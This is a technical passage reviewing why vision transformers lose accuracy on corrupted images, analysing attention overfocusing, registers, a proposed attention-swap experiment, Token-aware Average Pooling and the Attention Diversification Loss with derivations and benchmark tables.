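Changing the training images can improve robustness far more than RSPC does, even in a network without attention. Guo and colleagues list an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 60.6 for one trained with DeepAugment, which uses other networks to distort the training images. This 16.1-point improvement is ten times RSPC's largest gain on ImageNet, and clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.1% to 75.8%. However, the ResNet-50 had more room to improve, because its mCE started at 76.7, compared with 46.1 for FAN-B-Hybrid.

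Training has large effects in ViTs too. Zhou and colleagues showed this by changing the training recipe, and Gao and colleagues by fine-tuning on blurred images.

Training a transformer on distorted images could work partly by making its attention more stable, so these results do not rule out a role for attention. They do mean that a method that changes both the training images and the attention maps needs a control trained on the same images without the change to the attention maps.

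### Large pretrained networks

If concentrated attention made networks fragile in general, networks with prominent attention sinks should do badly on corrupted images. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the successor to DINOv2, compared several large pretrained networks on ImageNet-C. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on clean ImageNet images. Each image gave 1,024 patch tokens, about five times the usual 196.

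| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Images only | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Images only | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | Images only | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | Images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
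| Franca | Images only | 84.8 | 40.0 |

Strong sinks don't prevent a network from being robust. DINOv2 with registers still has them, mostly on the registers, yet its error is the third-lowest in the table and well below that of SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which are more accurate on clean images. FAN-B-Hybrid has an mCE of 46.1 and a raw error rate of 33.6% on ImageNet-C. DINOv2 does better on both measures, but it is also a far larger network trained on far more data.

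Noise may disrupt attention sinks on registers less than sinks on patches. It changes a patch token before the first layer because the token is computed from pixels. A register starts from the same learned vector for every image, so noise can affect it only through its attention to the patches. DINOv2 with registers is therefore a poor test of what happens when attention concentrates on a few image patches, as in FAN-B-Hybrid.

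The table cannot show whether networks with more concentrated attention are generally more fragile, because it doesn't include how concentrated each network's attention is. The networks also differ in size, training data and training method. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on images alone, yet their errors are 19.6 and 31.2. Differences in training could easily hide an effect of attention or create the appearance of one.

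Comparing the same network with and without registers would remove most of these differences. Baxevanakis and colleagues made this comparison for DINOv2 on clean ImageNet images. Registers raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the Small version, 0.38 in Base, 0.68 in Large and 0.39 in Giant.

The Small and Base versions gained about as much from registers as the Giant version, although they had no clear high-norm patches before registers were added. Registers therefore seem to help in some way other than by removing such patches, so a gain on corrupted images would not by itself show that removing the patches caused it.

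Darcet and colleagues trained versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT III with different numbers of registers, including none. No one appears to have published a comparison of these networks on ImageNet-C, which would not require retraining them.

### The attention-swap test

An experiment on a single trained network could test the third claim directly. The researcher passes a clean image through the network and stores the attention map of every head in every layer. The researcher then passes a corrupted copy of the image through the same network, replacing its attention maps with the stored ones but computing the values and feed-forward layers as usual. The researcher also does the reverse, running the clean image with the maps from the corrupted one.

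The earlier formula for the change in a head's output shows what each swap isolates. Let $A$ and $v$ be the clean weights and values, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta v$ the changes that corruption makes to them. In the first layer, where nothing else has changed yet, the errors in the head's output are:

| Image | Attention maps | Error in the head's output | Output in the two-token example |
|---|---|---|---|
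| Clean | Clean | None | 1.8 |
| Clean | Corrupted | $\Delta A\, v$ | 1.2 |
| Corrupted | Clean | $A\, \Delta v$ | −0.6 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | $\Delta A\, v + A\, \Delta v + \Delta A\, \Delta v$ | 0.6 |

The two-token example shows why attention maps must be swapped in both directions. On the clean image, the shifted weights lower the output from 1.8 to 1.2, so the shift looks harmful. On the corrupted image, the same shift raises the output from −0.6 to 0.6 and corrects the prediction. Only giving the corrupted image its clean maps tests whether the shift causes errors on corrupted images. The reverse swap tests whether shifted attention can cause errors when the content is intact.

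The share of the lost accuracy that clean maps restore is a natural summary:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{corrupted image, clean maps}) - \text{acc}(\text{corrupted image, own maps})}{\text{acc}(\text{clean image, own maps}) - \text{acc}(\text{corrupted image, own maps})}$$

For FAN-B-Hybrid, corruption lowers accuracy by 17.5 points, to 66.4%. If clean maps raised its accuracy on the corrupted images to 76%, $R$ would be 9.6/17.5, or 55%, and shifted attention would be a major cause of error. If they raised it only to 68%, $R$ would be 9%. A negative $R$ would mean that the shift was helping.

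Some of the recovery behind a high $R$ could come from the clean maps restoring information that the corruption removed. If fog hides a bird, the stored maps may still point to the patches where the bird is, which the network could not have found from the foggy image. One control is to use maps from a different clean image of the same class. If these help just as much, the benefit comes from normal-looking attention and does not depend on knowing where the object is.

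A low $R$ could also be misleading because the network has never processed noisy values with clean attention maps, and this unfamiliar combination can itself cause errors. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* found that setting registers to zero damaged the network mainly because zeros were so unlike anything it normally produced, which made the registers' content look more important than it was. Blending the two sets of attention maps in steps would reveal a sudden failure of this kind. Each blend is a valid attention map because the rows of a weighted average still sum to 1.

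The swap also requires the two images to line up. Noise, blur and fog leave objects in place, but elastic distortion moves parts of the image, so the attention map from the clean image could give weight to the wrong patches.

Even a high $R$ would show only that shifted attention causes errors, not that overfocusing is responsible. If overfocusing is responsible, swapping attention maps should help most in the heads whose attention is most concentrated and most similar across rows. Swapping maps one head at a time would test this. It would also distinguish null sinks, where a swap should change little, from heads that carry content.

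### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have run this swap between clean and corrupted copies of an image. The swap is a form of activation patching, a common method that copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied activation patching to a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained two objects, and its "corrupted" copy had one of them removed. The researchers copied token vectors in both directions between the two runs, layer by layer, and measured how far the network's answer moved between "one" and "two". But they copied whole token vectors, so attention weights and content changed together.

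Piórczyński and colleagues came closest to testing this with real corruptions. They ran corrupted images through the vision encoders of their three models and replaced the output of a single attention or feed-forward block with its output for the clean image. Corruption had lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Replacing one block's output restored at most about half of that loss, except at one feed-forward block near the end of one encoder. The most useful location differed between models.

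Replacing an attention block's output restores both its weights and its values, so restoring the weights alone should normally achieve less. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that one overfocused layer causes most of the damage. It does not show what would happen if every layer used its clean attention map at once.

They also tested whether the damage is concentrated in a few tokens. In the last encoder block of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, under Gaussian noise, they replaced randomly chosen corrupted tokens with their clean versions. Replacing about a third of the tokens recovered half of the lost accuracy. Choosing tokens by the size of their clean activations, which should favour high-norm sinks, changed the amount recovered, but accuracy still rose gradually as more tokens were replaced. By the end of these encoders, the damage had spread too widely to undo by repairing a handful of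 tokens. A few tokens could still have spread it in earlier layers.

*Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images with blur or diffusion-based noise, then restored parts of the vision encoders in several similar models. It found almost no relation between the causal importance of a part of the image and its position. For four of the models, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Attention heat maps may therefore be a poor guide to which tokens produce an error.

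Another experiment did isolate attention maps, but it moved them between networks. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), a pretrained teacher processes each image and passes only its attention maps to a student. The student starts from random weights, computes everything else itself, and learns to classify with these maps. According to Ponnock, students that learn to imitate a teacher's attention recover most of the clean accuracy they would gain from the teacher's full weights, so attention maps are useful. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that this benefit does not occur in every case.

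In that design, the student and teacher see the same image, and the student can adapt to the attention maps throughout training. A version of the swap test could reuse most of this setup if, after training, the teacher received a clean image and the student received a corrupted version of it.

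## Mixing neighbouring tokens before attention: Token-aware Average Pooling

Guo and colleagues proposed two remedies for overfocusing. The Attention Diversification Loss (ADL) is a training penalty that pushes output tokens to attend to different inputs. Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP) mixes each token with some of its neighbours before self-attention, in case the token holds little useful information but its neighbours hold more.

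### How TAP works

TAP arranges the tokens in their grid, 14 by 14 for a standard image, and processes them in $K$ parallel branches. The first branch leaves every token unchanged. Each of the others replaces every token with the average of nine tokens in a 3-by-3 pattern centred on it. These averaging branches differ in their dilation $d$, the spacing of the pattern. With $d=1$ the nine tokens are adjacent, with $d=2$ the pattern takes every second token, and with $d=3$ it takes every third.

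If $x_p$ is the token at grid position $p$, the branches compute

$$P_0(x)_p = x_p, \qquad P_d(x)_p = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{a,b\,\in\{-1,0,1\}} x_{p+(da,\,db)}$$

A small network called the dilation predictor, made of two 3-by-3 convolutions and a softmax, gives each token its own $K$ weights, which sum to 1. TAP's output is the weighted sum of the branches:

$$y_p = \sum_{d=0}^{K-1} w_{p,d}\,P_d(x)_p$$

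Self-attention then takes $y$ as input instead of $x$. Because the weights differ between tokens, the predictor could average a patch of plain sky over a wide area and leave a dog's eye almost unchanged.

Guo and colleagues use $K=4$ and put a TAP module in every layer. The table uses invented numbers to show how one component of one token passes through the four branches.

| Branch | Tokens it averages | Average | Weight | Contribution |
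|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | The token itself, with value 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $d=1$ | The token and eight others that total 34 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| $d=2$ | The token and eight others that total 25 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| $d=3$ | The token and eight others that total 7 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output | | | 1.00 | 2.70 |

The token is also the centre of the other three patterns, so its total share of the output is 0.50 + 0.50/9 = 0.56. The remaining 0.44 comes from 24 other tokens. The widest pattern spans seven tokens, or 112 pixels, which is half the width of the image.

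Larger patterns without gaps would cover the same area, but neighbouring outputs would be nearly the same. Two adjacent 7-by-7 averages share 42 of their 49 tokens, while two adjacent 3-by-3 averages with a dilation of 3 share none.

### What TAP does to a vertical line

TAP spreads attention in a way that the attention map does not show. Let $T$ be the matrix whose row $j$ lists how much each original token contributes to pooled token $j$. Values are a linear function of tokens, so, if $v_m$ is the value that token $m$ would have without pooling, the output for token $i$ is

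$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\sum_m T_{jm}\,v_m = \sum_m (AT)_{im}\,v_m$$

The network therefore weights the original tokens by $AT$, while the printed map shows only $A$. Suppose every output token puts all its attention on the token in the worked example. In each row of $AT$, that token has a weight of 0.56 and each of its eight closest neighbours has 0.033. The rows are still identical, since TAP spreads each row's weight over more tokens but nothing in its design makes the rows differ.

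In Guo and colleagues' example attention maps, tokens around the most important ones receive more attention than in the original FAN-B-Hybrid. One would expect this if averaging makes nearby tokens, and so their keys, more alike.

### Cost

Guo and colleagues count the operations in a standard attention layer with a grid of $H$ by $W$ tokens and $C$ channels as

$$4HWC^2 + 2(HW)^2C$$

The first term covers four linear maps, for the queries, keys, values and output. The second covers the dot products and the weighted sum of values. TAP adds

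$$11HWCK + 9HWK^2$$

The predictor's first convolution turns $C$ channels into $K$ and takes $9HWCK$ operations. Its second convolution takes $9HWK^2$. Guo and colleagues count $HWCK$ operations for the pooling and another $HWCK$ for the weighted sum.

With $H=W=14$, $C=448$ and $K=4$, attention takes 157.4 + 34.4 = 191.8 million operations and TAP adds 3.9 million, or 2.0%. This slightly undercounts TAP's operations, since averaging nine tokens takes more than one operation per value. Counting nine operations per value for each of the three pooling branches raises the overhead to only about 3%.

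The predictor has $9CK + 9K^2$ = 16,272 weights per layer, or about 0.26 million over 16 layers. This agrees with the network's reported growth from 50.4 to 50.7 million parameters. TAP takes a smaller share of the computation as images get larger, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the second attention term grows with the square of that number.

### Comparison with simpler mixing

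Guo and colleagues trained FAN-B-Hybrid with several ways of mixing neighbours before attention. These results date from 2023.

| Mixing before attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| 3-by-3 average | 50.4 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| 5-by-5 average | 50.4 | 82.7 | 45.5 |
| 3-by-3 convolution | 79.4 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| 5-by-5 convolution | 130.7 | 84.4 | 45.8 |
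| TAP with several kernel sizes, no dilation | 50.7 | 84.1 | 45.5 |
| TAP | 50.7 | 84.3 | 44.9 |

A fixed 3-by-3 average, which has no learned parameters, lowers mCE by 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 for TAP. It reduces clean accuracy somewhat, and a 5-by-5 average reduces it much more. Selecting the kernel size separately for each token restores the clean accuracy, but mCE is still 45.5. Using dilated kernels instead of larger ones lowers mCE to 44.9.

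The table lacks a useful control, dilated pooling with the same learned weights for every token. The results show that dilation helps, but without this control we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on each token having its own weights, which is what "token-aware" refers to.

The convolutions improved robustness surprisingly little, given that a convolution could learn to compute an average. Zhang (2019) found something similar in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, which used fixed smoothing filters inside convolutional networks. When Zhang let training adjust the filters, accuracy held, but predictions became less consistent when the image shifted by a few pixels. Ordinary training does not directly encourage filters to stay smooth.

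Part of TAP's gain is a general improvement in accuracy. Clean error fell from 16.1% to 15.7%, a relative reduction of 2.5%, and mCE fell by a similar 2.6%. The fixed averages lowered mCE but made clean accuracy worse. If FAN-B-Hybrid's raw error on ImageNet-C changes in proportion to its mCE, the network keeps about 79% of its clean accuracy under corruption without pooling, 80% with TAP and 81% with the 5-by-5 average. By that measure the 5-by-5 average is the most robust, though it is the crudest method and, unlike TAP, reduces clean accuracy.

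The gain also depends on the baseline. It would be only 0.3 points against Zhou and colleagues' lower mCE for the unmodified FAN-B-Hybrid. The comparison with 46.1 is fairer because Guo and colleagues trained both networks, but differences of a few tenths between single training runs mean little.

TAP's benefit does extend beyond one network and one benchmark. Guo and colleagues report these results for TAP alone:

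| Test | Network | Without TAP | With TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | RVT-B | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet-P, mFR (lower is better) | FAN-B-Hybrid | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Cityscapes-C, mIoU (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| ACDC, mIoU (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid | 60.6 | 62.7 |

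Accuracy under a five-step adversarial attack rose from 30.5% to 31.4%. This gain may not hold for other networks, since *AdaNCA* (2024) reports that TAP and ADL together made RVT less robust to attacks.

### Number of branches and position in the network

With $K=1$, TAP has no effect because its only branch leaves the tokens unchanged. The mCE falls as $K$ rises to 4, but adding more branches brings no significant improvement. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights are harder to learn when there are many candidate areas.

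The size of the grid may be another reason. A pattern with a dilation of 3 fits inside a 14-by-14 grid for only 64 of the 196 tokens, and one with a dilation of 4 fits for only 36. PyTorch's standard average-pooling routine, *AvgPool2d*, fills positions beyond the edge with zeros. A version of TAP that did the same would weaken most tokens in its widest branches.

Applying TAP to the first 30% of layers, where overfocusing is mild, tests whether TAP works by relieving overfocusing. If it does, TAP should have little effect there.

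| Layers with TAP | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| First 30% | 84.1 | 45.7 |
| Remaining 70% | 84.3 | 45.0 |
| All | 84.3 | 44.9 |

Guo and colleagues read this as support for their account, but the second group has more than twice as many layers. In a network with 16 attention layers, 30% is about five, so the improvement is 0.4/5 = 0.08 per layer in the early group and 1.1/11 = 0.10 in the later one. These gains are nearly equal, and TAP clearly helps in layers that barely overfocus.

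The weights the predictor learned would be more informative. According to Guo and colleagues, the predictor can turn TAP off where overfocusing is mild by giving all the weight to the unchanged branch, but they don't report whether this happens. They have released their code and pretrained models, so other researchers could check without training a new network.

### Averaging away the noise

TAP could also reduce errors in a way that has nothing to do with where attention goes. If noise adds an independent error to each token, averaging cancels part of it, while content that neighbouring tokens share survives. Suppose each component of each token has an error with variance $\sigma^2$. After TAP, the variance for token $p$ is

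$$\sigma^2 \sum_m T_{pm}^2$$

In the worked example, the squared weights sum to 0.32, so the typical error shrinks to √0.32 ≈ 57% of its original size. A plain 3-by-3 average would reduce it to a third. Averaging therefore makes the queries, keys and values less noisy, even if attention stays concentrated on the same few tokens.

This account can explain why dilation helps. FAN-B-Hybrid begins with convolutions that mix neighbouring parts of the image, so adjacent tokens probably have similar errors, which averaging cannot cancel well. Tokens two or three steps apart should have more independent errors. The multi-kernel version of TAP mixes in more of the adjacent tokens and has a worse mCE than the dilated version.

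Smoothing can improve robustness even in convolutional networks without attention. In *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, Park and Kim (2021) limited how large the values in a network's feature maps could be, then averaged each 2-by-2 group of neighbouring points. The averaging reduced variation in the feature maps and filtered out high-frequency noise. It also improved a ResNet-18's predictions on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Without the limiting step, however, averaging made some networks worse.

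### Which corruptions improve

If TAP works by cancelling noise, it should help much more with noise than with blur, because averaging can cancel detail that noise has added but cannot restore detail that blur has removed. If TAP instead works by relieving overfocusing, it should help wherever corruption moves attention, which may well include blur.

Zhang's experiment provides a comparison without attention. It added a fixed smoothing filter to a ResNet-50 wherever the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. The last two columns below give the percentage change in error, so negative numbers are improvements. AlexNet's error rates do not affect these percentages.

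| Corruption | FAN-B-Hybrid, corruption error | With TAP | Change with TAP (%) | Change in ResNet-50 with smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.1 | 36.0 | −10.2 | −6.4 |
| Shot noise | 39.3 | 36.3 | −7.7 | −6.6 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 34.2 | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Defocus blur | 51.6 | 52.7 | +2.2 | −1.8 |
| Glass blur | 64.0 | 65.1 | +1.7 | −2.8 |
| Motion blur | 47.5 | 45.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 |
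| Zoom blur | 55.0 | 54.9 | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| Snow | 40.2 | 39.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Frost | 44.0 | 42.4 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Fog | 37.0 | 35.7 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Brightness | 36.7 | 37.4 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Contrast | 34.2 | 33.2 | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 61.6 | 62.8 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Pixelation | 53.3 | 48.9 | −8.3 | −8.0 |
| JPEG compression | 51.9 | 49.5 | −4.6 | −7.5 |

TAP's largest gains are on pixelation and the three kinds of noise. Noise accounts for about half of the fall in mCE, while the average over the four blurs hardly changes. Results on defocus and glass blur get slightly worse, which is consistent with TAP averaging out noise and is evidence against it protecting attention from corruption in general.

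Smoothing in ResNet-50 produces a similar profile. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.74, so a network without attention can show most of TAP's pattern.

The result on motion blur doesn't fit this explanation. Motion blur adds no independent noise, and smoothing left ResNet-50's error on it almost unchanged, yet TAP reduced FAN-B-Hybrid's error by 3.8%. More stable attention might be responsible, or the wider patterns might gather parts of an object that the blur has smeared over several patches. The reduction could also be chance, since Guo and colleagues give one result per corruption and don't estimate how much these figures vary between training runs.

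Results on fog and contrast rule out the simplest version of the noise-averaging account, in which TAP acts like a blur applied to the image. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered high frequencies out of images before passing them to a network. This improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast, which mostly change low frequencies. TAP improved results on both, as did Zhang's internal smoothing. Averaging features inside a network evidently has different effects from blurring its input, perhaps because the features have already captured some of the fine detail.

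The pattern is much the same in segmentation. On Cityscapes-C, TAP raised average mIoU from 62.1% to 66.9% under the four noise corruptions, but only from 68.2% to 68.9% under the four blurs. Under glass blur, TAP improved mIoU by 2.3 points but made classification on ImageNet-C slightly worse, so that small drop deserves little weight.

However, ADL also achieved a large gain on noise without pooling any tokens, lowering the Gaussian-noise error to 35.6, slightly below TAP's 36.0. Noise averaging could therefore explain most of TAP's benefit, but TAP's pattern of gains across corruptions does not establish that it does. *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (2024) trained FAN networks with labels for individual patches and reports its clearest gains on digital and weather corruptions instead.

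### The shift that remains

In Guo and colleagues' example maps, attention still shifts visibly between the clean and noisy images when the network has TAP but not ADL. Across ImageNet, TAP raised the similarity between clean and noisy maps, but by much less than ADL did.

The remaining shift in attention fits noise averaging, which can make tokens less noisy without preventing attention from shifting. The modest rise in similarity fits both accounts, because less noisy queries and keys should produce more stable attention, and wider attention raises cosine similarity by itself.

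Smoothing and stable attention can also work together. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. Their embedding layers had learned to filter out high frequencies, and their first attention layers had learned patterns that hardly depended on the input and relied on stable regions without meaningful content. The fine-tuning targeted adversarial noise rather than common corruptions.

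Testing two variants of TAP would help separate the mechanisms. One would compute only its values from pooled tokens, and the other only its queries and keys. If the gain comes from averaging out noise in the content, the first variant should keep most of it. Guo and colleagues compute all three from pooled tokens, so their results cannot distinguish between the mechanisms.

Changing the noise would take less compute, because it needs no retraining. If the noise were the same across blocks of 112 by 112 pixels, most neighbouring tokens would have similar errors, and averaging them would cancel very little. Any advantage for TAP on such images would have to come from something other than averaging out noise.

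## Penalising identical attention: the Attention Diversification Loss

ADL adds a term to the training loss that rises when different output tokens attend to the same input tokens. It therefore targets row similarity, one of the two properties that define overfocusing. Unlike TAP, which changes the tokens that enter self-attention, ADL leaves the network's architecture unchanged, so it adds no parameters and no computation after training.

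### How the loss works

ADL compares attention rows using cosine similarity, which small weights can distort. Suppose two rows of a 196-token map each put 10% of their weight on a different token and spread the rest evenly. Their cosine similarity is still 0.36 because of the small weights they share.

Guo and colleagues remove this background with a threshold. They keep the weights that are at least $\tau/N$ and set the rest to zero:

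$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge \tau/N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With their setting of $\tau = 2$ and 196 tokens, the cutoff is 0.0102, twice the weight that even attention would give each token. This cutoff reduces the similarity of the two rows above to 0.

Comparing all pairs of rows would take 19,110 comparisons for 196 tokens, and about 33.6 million for the 8,192 tokens of a street scene. Guo and colleagues instead compare each row with the mean row $\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{A}_i$, which takes one comparison per row. They average the results over the rows and then over the network's $L$ layers:

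$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{A}_i^{(l)} \cdot \bar{A}^{(l)}}{\lVert \hat{A}_i^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{A}^{(l)}\rVert}$$

This shortcut loses little. Suppose all the thresholded rows have the same length. Let $u_i$ be row $i$ rescaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the mean of these rescaled rows. The loss for one layer is then the average of $u_i \cdot m / \lVert m \rVert$, which equals $\lVert m \rVert$. Since $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is the average of $u_i \cdot u_j$ over all pairs,

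$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)}_{\text{ADL}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(\hat{A}_i, \hat{A}_j)}$$

For rows of equal length, then, comparing with the mean row ranks attention maps in the same order as comparing every pair.

The network trains on the usual classification loss plus the penalty, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

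### What the loss rewards

If every token attends to the same token, all the cosines are 1, so the loss is 1. If every token attends only to itself, each row matches only itself, so the double sum is $N$. For $N = 196$, the loss is then $\sqrt{N/N^2} = 1/\sqrt{196} = 1/14$, or about 0.07. The table gives the loss for other 196-token maps with $\tau = 2$.

| How each token divides its attention | Loss |
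|---|---|
| All on one shared token | 1.00 |
| 2% on one shared token, the rest evenly | 1.00 |
| 40% on a shared token, 40% on itself, the rest evenly | 0.71 |
| 20% on a shared token, 60% on itself, the rest evenly | 0.33 |
| Equally among 49 tokens, with all tokens equally popular | 0.50 |
| Equally among 9 tokens, with all tokens equally popular | 0.21 |
| All on itself | 0.07 |
| Exactly evenly among all tokens | 0/0 |

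The attention in the second row of the table is almost uniform, but it has the highest possible loss. Only the shared token is above the threshold, so all the thresholded attention rows point in the same direction. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so reducing a shared peak from 100% to 2% does not lower the loss.

When every token receives the same total attention and each row divides its weight equally among $k$ tokens, the loss is $\sqrt{k/N}$ for any $k$ up to 98, so it falls as rows become more concentrated. ADL therefore encourages rows to differ from one another and can favour concentrating on fewer tokens, which makes "spreading attention" a poor description of it.

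Perfectly even attention gives each token a weight of 1/196. This is below the threshold, so every row becomes a zero vector, and the published equations divide zero by zero. PyTorch's standard cosine-similarity function avoids this by setting a small minimum for the denominator, which makes the similarity 0. If the training code does the same, perfectly even attention has a lower loss than diagonal attention.

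### Why training produced a diagonal

In Guo and colleagues' example maps, the networks trained with ADL learned diagonal rather than even attention, with each token attending mostly to itself and taking smaller amounts from other tokens. The supplement shows the same pattern in all the layers it illustrates. The loss weights every layer equally, so the penalty applies just as strongly in early layers, where overfocusing was already mild.

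This may be because gradually evening out an overfocused network's attention leaves the loss at 1 until the shared peak drops below the threshold. Moving weight from the shared token to a different token in each row, by contrast, lowers the loss steadily, as the third and fourth rows of the table illustrate.

A newly initialised network usually starts with nearly even attention, which ADL mostly does not penalise. But training for classification leads the network to attend to some tokens more than others. Once a few weights rise above the threshold, ADL increases the loss when different rows concentrate on the same tokens.

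Any arrangement in which each token attends to a different one would score 1/14, including one where every token attends to its right-hand neighbour. The easiest arrangement to learn is probably the one where each token attends to itself, because a token's query and key come from the same vector and the network can match them without locating any other token.

Making only a few heads diagonal may also be enough to reduce the loss. According to Ponnock, the released code averages the heads before computing the loss, a step the published equations omit. Suppose a layer has eight heads, of which two are purely diagonal and six attend evenly to all tokens. In the averaged map, each token gives itself a weight of 0.254 and every other token 0.004. Only the diagonal passes the threshold, so the layer's loss is 1/14, the same as if all eight heads were diagonal.

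Guo and colleagues trained FAN-B-Hybrid with both TAP and ADL and examined the eight attention heads in its last layer. Two heads followed the diagonal, while the other six had different patterns that extended across the whole image. Guo and colleagues describe the two groups as local and global filters.

This training also cut the similarity between heads from 0.63 to 0.27, although ADL never compares one head with another. Two diagonal heads alone would not explain this drop, because the average similarity would still be 0.60 if the other six heads all attended evenly. Those six global heads must therefore also differ from one another.

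### What tokens lose when they attend to themselves

A purely diagonal attention head gives each token only a transformed copy of its own content, so no information passes between tokens. The residual connection and the feed-forward network already do this.

Guo and colleagues suggest that weak exchange between tokens in each layer is enough because its effects build up with depth. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the residual connection and self-attention each supply half of a token's new vector, and 95% of each token's attention is on itself. Then only 2.5% of the vector comes from other tokens in each layer, but after 16 layers about a third of it does ($1 - 0.975^{16} = 0.33$).

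As *AdaNCA* points out, FAN also adds a separate class-attention stage that gathers information from the patches for the classifier, while RVT averages all the tokens. Both networks can therefore classify an image from many patches even if those patches have exchanged little information beforehand.

Adding ADL alone did not reduce clean accuracy, which went from 83.9% to 84.0% in FAN-B-Hybrid and stayed at 82.6% in RVT-B. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so they may be a weak test of long-range information exchange. Street scenes are a better test, and mIoU on clean street images rose slightly, from 82.2% to 82.4%.

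Diagonal attention could also make a network more robust for a reason unrelated to where attention moves. When all tokens attend to one noisy token, they all receive its error, and averaging them at the end of the network cancels none of it. If each token attends to itself instead, independent errors stay independent, and averaging all 196 tokens reduces the error to about 1/14 of a single token's. The benefit would be much smaller if the shared token were a null sink.

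### Results on corrupted images

ADL improved every robustness score that Guo and colleagues reported for FAN-B-Hybrid in 2023, and adding TAP improved each one further.

| Test | Baseline | ADL | TAP and ADL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean accuracy (%) | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 46.1 | 44.4 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-P, mFR (lower is better) | 31.3 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
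| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 39.6 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 52.7 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Cityscapes-C, mIoU (%) | 67.3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| ACDC, mIoU (%) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

ADL alone did better than TAP alone on all six robustness tests, while TAP accounted for most of the gain in clean accuracy. Their benefits overlap. ADL lowered the mCE by 1.7 points and TAP by 1.2, but together they lowered it by 2.4 rather than 2.9. On ACDC, the separate gains add up to 4.6 points, but the combined gain was 3.0.

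RSPC, the training method that aligns the features of clean and altered images, achieved a similar improvement without penalising attention. It brought the same network to an mCE of 44.5, almost exactly the score with ADL.

The combination also helped in three other architectures:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%), before and after | mCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0 → 82.4 | 48.5 → 46.6 |
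| Swin-B | 83.4 → 84.0 | 54.4 → 51.9 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 → 83.1 | 46.8 → 44.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.3 | 46.1 → 43.7 |

Swin-B improved the most, but its mCE remained worse than that of an unmodified DeiT-B, so these two methods remove only part of what makes Swin fragile.

Guo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for any of these results, and they give the mCE for ADL alone as 44.4, 44.3 and 44.1 in different tables. These differences are small compared with the gain of 1.7 points, but they are about half as large as the 0.7 points that TAP adds to ADL.

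Ponnock's small ViTs give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Three fully trained networks that differed only in their random seed kept between 70.7% and 71.2% of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-C. ADL's gain on FAN-B-Hybrid is roughly 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, larger than that range. The networks and datasets differ, so the comparison only suggests that the gain is probably real.

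### Choosing λ and τ

Guo and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10, each ten times the last. The mCE improved as $\lambda$ increased to 1 and became much worse at 10.

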